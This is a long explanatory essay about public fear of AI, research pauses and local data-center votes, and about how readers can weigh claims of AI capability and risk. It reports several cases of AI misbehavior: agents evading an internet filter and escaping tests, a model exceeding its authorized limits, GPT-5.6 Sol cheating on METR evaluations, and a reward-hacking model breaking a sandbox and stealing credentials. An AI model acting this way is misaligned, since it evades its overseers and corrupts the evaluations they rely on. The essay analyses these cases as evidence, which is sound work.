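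It is harder to tell how much public fear contributed to OpenAI's next pause. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The following week, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. By then senators were investigating the company and people across the country were arguing about extinction, which may have made its managers more cautious. Still, both decisions followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, and a company that halts work after such failures is not a victim of public alarm.

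These pauses also stopped some safety work, because both companies suspended evaluations, one of the main ways to find out what a model might do. The Stanford panel of 2016 had warned that fear could hinder research on making AI safe. The pauses are a small example of something similar, although the fear was the companies' own and they had good reason for it.

Staff have also put pressure on the companies. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future after many employees objected. Employees also wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Because this pressure came from people who work in AI, any effect it had on the pace of research can't be attributed to outsiders.

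Some AI developers have slowed large training runs because of their own alarm, which may not count as public fear. The known delays lasted weeks, or a few months at most, and no American or European law seems to have stopped a run.

### Universities

If public fear has quietly restricted research, it has most likely done so at universities, but there is almost no evidence either way. Few researchers in Severin Field's survey thought that safety work often slows progress, but this doesn't show whether public controversy slows it.

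Counting lost grants would not be enough to show that public fear has restricted AI research. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half while protecting its spending on AI. In such a year, an AI laboratory could easily lose money because its university was short of funds or because a grant in a neighboring subject had disappeared, and neither loss would be due to public warnings about AI like Geoffrey Hinton's.

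Fear could also reduce academic research by discouraging people from starting Ph.D.s, an effect funders wouldn't record. At the picnic in San Francisco, Skye Gunasekaran, a researcher at a software company who studies how AI agents work together, said she was questioning her plans to get a Ph.D. Five or six years of study looks like a poor choice to someone who doubts that ordinary life will last that long. We can't generalize to other students from one person at a picnic organized by worried people. Universities could learn how common this is by asking applicants who turn down a place why they did so.

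### Data-center sites

The most effective opponents of AI since 2023 have been people who don't want a data center nearby. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count slightly different sets, and Ballotpedia's figure for the year so far is 46 of 47 decided measures (cited in Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to add public hearings for large industrial projects.

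Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the results when it says that all the other places either banned construction or halted every planned facility. Urbana and Hubbard, in Ohio, did vote for outright bans, by more than three to one, but many measures apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. Twenty-five megawatts is roughly what 20,000 American homes use, so the cap would allow an ordinary data center but exclude the kind that trains frontier models. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

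Few of these voters seem to have been trying to prevent extinction. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B (in a story republished by Mother Jones) that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Others complained about pollution and about having no say in what companies built near them. Texas's August pause on grid approvals likewise applies to a site's electricity supply, whether its computers would train a chatbot or stream films. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats then used unease about data centers to unseat the governor of Texas and a senator from Ohio. Warnings about superintelligence may have made people less willing to tolerate noise and high bills for AI's sake, but nobody has measured that.

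These votes have clearly restricted building, but they may hardly affect research if the companies can build elsewhere. If enough places refuse new data centers, existing ones become more valuable, and National Law Review expects that their owners may be able to charge more rent. Google owns many of its own data centers, so this would hurt it less than a start-up or university that rents its computing. Ohio voters could then unintentionally make research more expensive for those with the least money to do it.

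### The missing comparison

Nobody knows how much AI research would have happened since 2023 if people had been less alarmed. Jeffrey Furman and his colleagues could compare stem cell research with research on RNA interference, but no comparable field developed alongside frontier AI. Comparing the United States with China would not help much, since American export controls have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

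The thresholds in the new laws offer a better way to test whether regulation discourages research. If rules that begin at 10²⁶ operations do discourage it, companies should start training models just below that threshold. A researcher who found many training runs at 90% of the threshold and hardly any at 110% would have good evidence that a rule had changed what people built. The largest companies are so far above the threshold that they can't avoid it this way, so the test would mostly measure the effect on smaller ones.

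To study the effect on universities, someone could compare grant applications on subjects that frighten people, such as AI systems that improve themselves, with applications on equally fashionable subjects that don't, such as AI that reads medical scans. The comparison should run from before 2023 to after September 2026 and include rejected applications along with the reviewers' comments. A new survey could also reuse the questions about dropped topics from Joanna Kempner's survey of health researchers, but it should add a comparison group and include students.

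To study how local votes affected data centers, researchers could follow each project planned in towns that voted on restrictions to see whether the company canceled, shrank or moved it, and do the same for projects in similar towns that held no vote. The usual method of comparing towns where a ban barely passed with towns where one barely failed won't work, because 77% of voters across all the measures chose restrictions and hardly any results were close.

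Any study of the RAISE Act should begin before the end of 2026. Once the law takes effect, companies will have a reason to say they had been planning something larger, and that claim will be much harder to check.

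## How to judge claims about AI capabilities and dangers

In October 2026 a friend sent Josh Marshall, who founded Talking Points Memo, a RAND Corporation report on AI risk. Marshall liked its recommendations, which he summarized as making sure new AI systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them, and letting accountable public institutions decide. But in his Talking Points Memo article *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he writes that the report's footnotes led overwhelmingly to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the institutes around them. Marshall had already concluded that these people were sloppy thinkers with questionable values. He couldn't name anyone more reliable, though, and he admits that this leaves his own analysis "very incomplete".

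Many readers can't check the technical work themselves, and the people who can check it disagree. Distrusting people who warn of a danger doesn't help much, because an unreliable person can still be right, and Marshall accepts that the risks may be real.

### Evidence a novice can use

The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote about this problem in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagined a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other, and he listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use:

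- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of their expertise, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices often can't follow an expert's arguments, but Goldman thought they could still notice whether one expert answers an opponent's objections while the opponent just repeats himself. He warned that this is indirect evidence, since a quick answer may only show skill at debating.

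*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) suggests a way to apply this to AI. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, says he is no expert on extinction risk. He thinks of the debate as having layers. The bottom layer holds the objections people think of when they first hear about the risk, the next holds the standard replies, and the layers above hold replies to those replies. In January 2025, in an unreleased three-hour recorded conversation, he told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now says his arguments were little more than bottom-layer ones.

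Without settling who is right, a reader can check whether a speaker addresses the standard reply to their argument. A skeptic who says that machines have no desires should answer Stuart Russell's point that a machine pursuing almost any objective would resist being switched off. Someone who says that a superintelligence would foresee our attempt to switch it off should explain what happens with the less capable machines that come first. A speaker who has never heard the standard reply probably hasn't thought about the question for long. The test is less useful for choosing between experienced speakers, because people can elaborate a bad argument for centuries.

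Credentials don't settle much in the debate over AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, but they disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, and the award wasn't for predicting AI's effects on people. Nearly everyone in the debate has a motive, so pointing one out rarely shows whether a claim is true.

Track records can be the easiest evidence for a novice to use. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up on the predicted day and see whether the astronomer was right. Readers can check many claims about what AI will be able to do in the same way, but they can't check claims about extinction like this.

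### When witnesses share a source

Goldman also explained why counting the experts on each side can mislead. If a guru's thousand followers would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence for what he says.

Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A witness then supports it, and she is three times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. The odds triple to 3 to 9, or 25%. If another equally reliable witness independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. But if he is only repeating what she told him, the probability stays at 25%, however sure he sounds.

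Many real cases fall between independent agreement and repetition. Someone who learned the argument for extinction risk from Bostrom's book and then spent years looking for mistakes in it adds some evidence by agreeing. If that person's agreement multiplied the odds by 1.5, the chance would rise from 25% to about 33%.

Marshall therefore had a fair reason to treat RAND's report as not fully independent. But the footnotes don't show whether RAND's researchers checked the arguments before citing them, and any subject with few authors will have repetitive footnotes. Skeptics also repeat their arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, published the same case against extinction probabilities in 2024 and again in September 2026.

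News coverage can make a single source look like several. The Los Angeles Times and other newspapers around the world reported Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, but all of them drew on the same posts on X. Some coverage also made the figure sound more official than it was. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) calls it "Anthropic's admission", while Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Hubinger was giving his personal view and that the company has not officially adopted any figure.

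### Five kinds of claim

It also helps to ask what kind of claim someone is making, because each kind needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | What counts as evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | A model scored 62.7% on a test | The test, the conditions and the full results | Anyone with access to the model and the test |
| Extrapolated trend | AI will handle month-long tasks by a certain year | Past data, and reasons to think the trend will last | Anyone with the data, and everyone once the year arrives |
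| Causal mechanism | Training a model to win at any cost makes it break other rules | Experiments on existing models, and an argument for each step | Builders for the training, other specialists for what follows |
| Probability of an unprecedented event | AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone | The reasoning behind the number | Nobody can check the number, but many people can check the reasoning |
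| Policy | Governments should pause AI development | Likely costs and effects, and a view of who may impose risks on whom | Economists and lawyers for the effects, voters for the values |

People often combine a factual claim, a forecast, and a policy proposal in one argument. For example, someone might say that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so they will soon be able to break into anything, so we must stop building them. A listener can accept that the break-in happened but doubt the forecast and reject the policy.

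The steps by which AI would cause a catastrophe deserve more attention than they get, because they are the part of a warning that outsiders and AI developers can most usefully examine together. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining these steps. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI. They learned this approach by studying predictions of environmental collapse.

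Financial Express describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit flaws in the way they rewarded it. In later cyber tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure. This is good evidence that such training can lead to wider misbehavior, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The newspaper adds that these experiments don't show today's systems can escape into the real world, but by the time it published this, OpenAI's agents had already got out of a test and attacked a real company.

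### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

Even a measured capability can be hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. The organization that runs the test reported two scores for the same model on the same day, and both are correct.

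The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the organization's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

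Astra's score seems to have depended more on memory than on extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting turned off on the harness that preserved its reasoning state. This was 34 points higher than its score on the standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

Many news outlets mistakenly compared Astra's score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, even though the two had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. TNW acknowledged making the same mistake in its launch coverage.

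OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that letting Sol retain its reasoning and condense long conversations had tripled its scores. If the 7.8% score would also have tripled, Sol would have scored about 23% with those settings. Astra would then have improved on Sol about fourfold with the extra memory and eightfold without it. Both are very large improvements, but a reader who compared 99.9% with 7.8% would think the improvement was nearly thirteenfold.

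The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, because every company's model is tested with the same standard harness. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what Astra can do when OpenAI's engineers set it up well. That should usually matter more to people who worry about dangerous capabilities, since a criminal or a company will use whatever set-up works.

Neither score shows that Astra can do a particular job. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls this a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people think it measures. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling the law, which language models are good at, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. Narayanan and Kapoor say the only sure way to find out whether a system is useful is to build the product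 and test it with professionals.

This is a good reason to doubt that a high score means mass unemployment is coming, since a law firm, for example, needs software that is right nearly every time. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a hacker can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once.

### A test that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on

In June, the testing group METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and looked for the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this "50% time horizon" doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

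But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. By METR's usual rule, an attempt that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole is a failure. The result then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
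| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic. The highest figure for Sol is nearly seven working weeks. Someone graphing AI progress could therefore use Sol to show that progress had stalled or that it had accelerated sharply, depending on which figure they chose.

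Leaving out the cheating discarded results from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the range is so wide. R&D World quotes METR's statement that it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is barely a measurement, because none of the tasks takes a person nearly that long and the figure depends on extending a curve well past the data.

The cheating is itself useful evidence about whether the model follows instructions. METR's post also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. The post still made OpenAI's model look bad, which suggests that the company didn't block all bad news, but readers can't know what an unreviewed version would have included.

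OpenAI later built its own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target. According to the English version of its launch announcement, Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Weeks later, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor because it had not reliably stayed within its limits, so a perfect score on a company's own test of one model is weak evidence of how the next one will behave.

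### Claude and the enzyme

On September 23, 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then examined the claim in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Laboratory tests are needed to establish whether the enzymes work as described. Whether the system was new depends on what biologists already knew, including in unpublished work. To find out what Claude contributed, someone would need to see what people told it and what it produced in return. The Copenhagen group's account is consistent with the claim that Claude helped, but makes it much harder to believe that Claude discovered the system alone. The group also has an interest in getting credit for its work, so outsiders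 would need the records to judge the matter.

The people who raised the doubt were biologists who knew the enzymes, not people who train language models.

In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues raise similar questions about Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. They point out that the prompt was, by Google's account, "many thousands of lines" long. Google didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs, and it didn't report checking whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. Still, Kapoor and his colleagues accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

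### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor are much more critical of extinction forecasts. Their 2024 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy," goes through the ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a risk from AI is to use past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. No past case resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. People have compared it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons are no evidence of whether anyone can build such a machine or control it.

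Another way to estimate a risk is to use a theory. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

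Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that he can estimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to have a 95% chance of showing that F is better.

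That number is so large partly because they have F and G forecast different events, so luck obscures the difference between them. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation suggests about 100,000 events would be enough, including about 1,000 with a true probability below 1%. But nobody has a record like that either, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't use a good record on elections to decide whether to believe an extinction forecast of 1% or one in a million.

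They also doubt that officials know how to use these probability estimates. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

In the preface to the reissued essay, AI as Normal Technology says that Narayanan and Kapoor don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or object to numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan even advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

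### Acting without a reliable number

The 2024 essay is weakest near the end, where Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase extinction risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their blog when it was called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about extinction are so unreliable. This is a good objection, because their argument shows that we don't know the risk, and without knowing it we can't easily tell whether a policy will raise or lower it.

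In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that assigning probabilities to such events can be useful for policy. A number at least makes it clear what somebody means. Enrico Fermi's "remote possibility" turned out to be 10%, and Isidor Rabi could object only once he had heard the figure. But probabilities make forecasters accountable only when the forecasts come due, so the case for using them is much stronger for AI's abilities than for extinction.

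The group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario attacks a different part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case in *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper calls a risk speculative if more research might show that it is zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. The paper classes catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war.

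In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project replies that forecasters don't have an objective probability for nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two teams of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. AI Futures Project admits that AI is the harder case, but sees the difference as one of degree. It also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously even though nobody has a precise model of it.

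The reply then turns to early March 2020, when some people thought the new coronavirus was too speculative a threat to prepare for because nobody had proved it would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan. AI Futures Project argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if you were certain you were safe.

That is right, but the comparison with Covid makes warnings about AI look better supported than they are. Viruses had caused pandemics before, and anyone could watch the case counts grow. AI has never caused a comparable catastrophe, and no measure of the danger is as direct as a case count. AI Futures Project mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910 as a scare that proved unfounded, and there have been many others.

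In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the smaller claim that we can't rule out at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade, and can't be confident humanity would survive it. He thinks this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open which precautions.

One commenter replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He pointed out that computing must have seemed to be advancing very fast in 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer, but that a century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one. Chappell answered that giving something a 1% chance is very different from predicting it. He is right, and Lovelace could have given computers a 1% chance of arriving within ten years without being foolish. Another commenter objected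 that such a modest claim is almost impossible to refute, because if ten years pass without superintelligence, the person who made it can still say that 1% was a reasonable estimate.

### What to make of Hubinger's 10%

By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, Hubinger's figure rests only on his judgment. He has no past cases and no theory that would produce a number, and nobody could check his record on comparable events. The figure is also imprecise, since "more than 10%" could mean 90%. A legislator would be mistaken to treat it like an insurer's estimate.

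Chappell's argument doesn't depend on Hubinger's estimate being accurate. If the estimate were ten times too high, the chance would still be about 1% within a decade, which Chappell thinks is enough to justify research and some precautions. But this reasoning would not help a legislator choose between a reporting rule and a ban.

According to Financial Express, Hubinger also wrote that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and were not clearly on track to have one. Readers should give this claim more weight than his 10% figure, which got far more attention. As head of alignment science at a leading lab, he is in a good position to know whether such a plan exists. Other researchers could prove him wrong by producing one, and journalists could ask OpenAI and Google DeepMind for theirs.

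### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions take away other people's freedom. Writing in May 2026, they added that the burden should grow as a measure becomes more extraordinary. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it takes effect before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They rate voluntary testing before release as low on this scale.

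A commenter on Marcus's blog makes the point that p(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, matters only in relation to a specific decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a rule on reporting incidents would cost $100 million and remove 1% of the risk, and a long pause would cost $1 trillion and remove half of it. The reporting rule pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, while the pause does so only if the chance is above 20%. Two people who put the chance at 1% and 15% disagree a great deal, but by this calculation both should want the reporting rule and not the pause.

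This calculation is unreliable when the possible harm is extinction. If we value each of 8.2 billion lives at only $1 million, the loss is $8,200 trillion, and the same pause becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 0.024%, which no forecaster can tell from 0.0024%. Gowers makes a similar calculation when he says that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever you give up by believing.

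They are right to be suspicious of it, but calling it a wager doesn't make the loss any smaller. A measure that sacrifices this much is better judged by whether it would really remove half the risk. A pause in one country might hand the lead to another, giving up a great deal while removing very little risk. People who want a pause should have to explain how it would work, which they can do without a reliable p(doom).

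The burden of proof also depends on what kind of activity building a frontier model is. If it is an ordinary business activity, the people who want to restrict it should make their case, but if it exposes everyone else to a serious danger, the company should make its own. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a drug is safe before they can sell it, and the government does not first have to prove that it is dangerous. Marshall makes the same comparison with munitions makers. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the first view and Marshall from the second, and a better estimate of the risk would bring them only somewhat closer.

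### Opponents who name their tests in advance

In July 2025, several people from both sides of this argument spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none. That November, they published an article about what they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had all worked on *AI 2027*.

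All five thought that AI might beat human experts on most existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that at the end of 2029 it might still fail at a task as simple as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both sides had allowed for Astra's near-perfect score, so it gives a reader almost no reason to prefer one side to the other. Before the article came out, supporters of either side could have claimed the result as a victory.

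They also named some things that would surprise them. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If Claude had found its enzyme system without help, that would have counted against all of them, so what the Copenhagen group told Claude matters a lot. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, which may already count against them. It is unclear from the article whether mathematics counts as science, or how much help an AI can have before its discovery stops being independent.

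Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people do at least as well and more cheaply, arrives and spreads within a decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving themselves. *AI 2027* has no equally clear point of failure. After it was published, its authors moved their median dates for strong AGI later, to between 2030 and 2035, and a forecast is hard to refute if its date can keep moving.

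The group planned to develop measurements that would show early which future is coming. The most informative ones would probably track how much AI research is done by AI systems, and whether this speeds up progress or something else, such as a lack of real-world data, holds it back. Most of that evidence would appear first inside AI companies. This is partly why both sides want the companies to publish what their systems can do and what goes wrong, and want stronger protection for employees who speak out.
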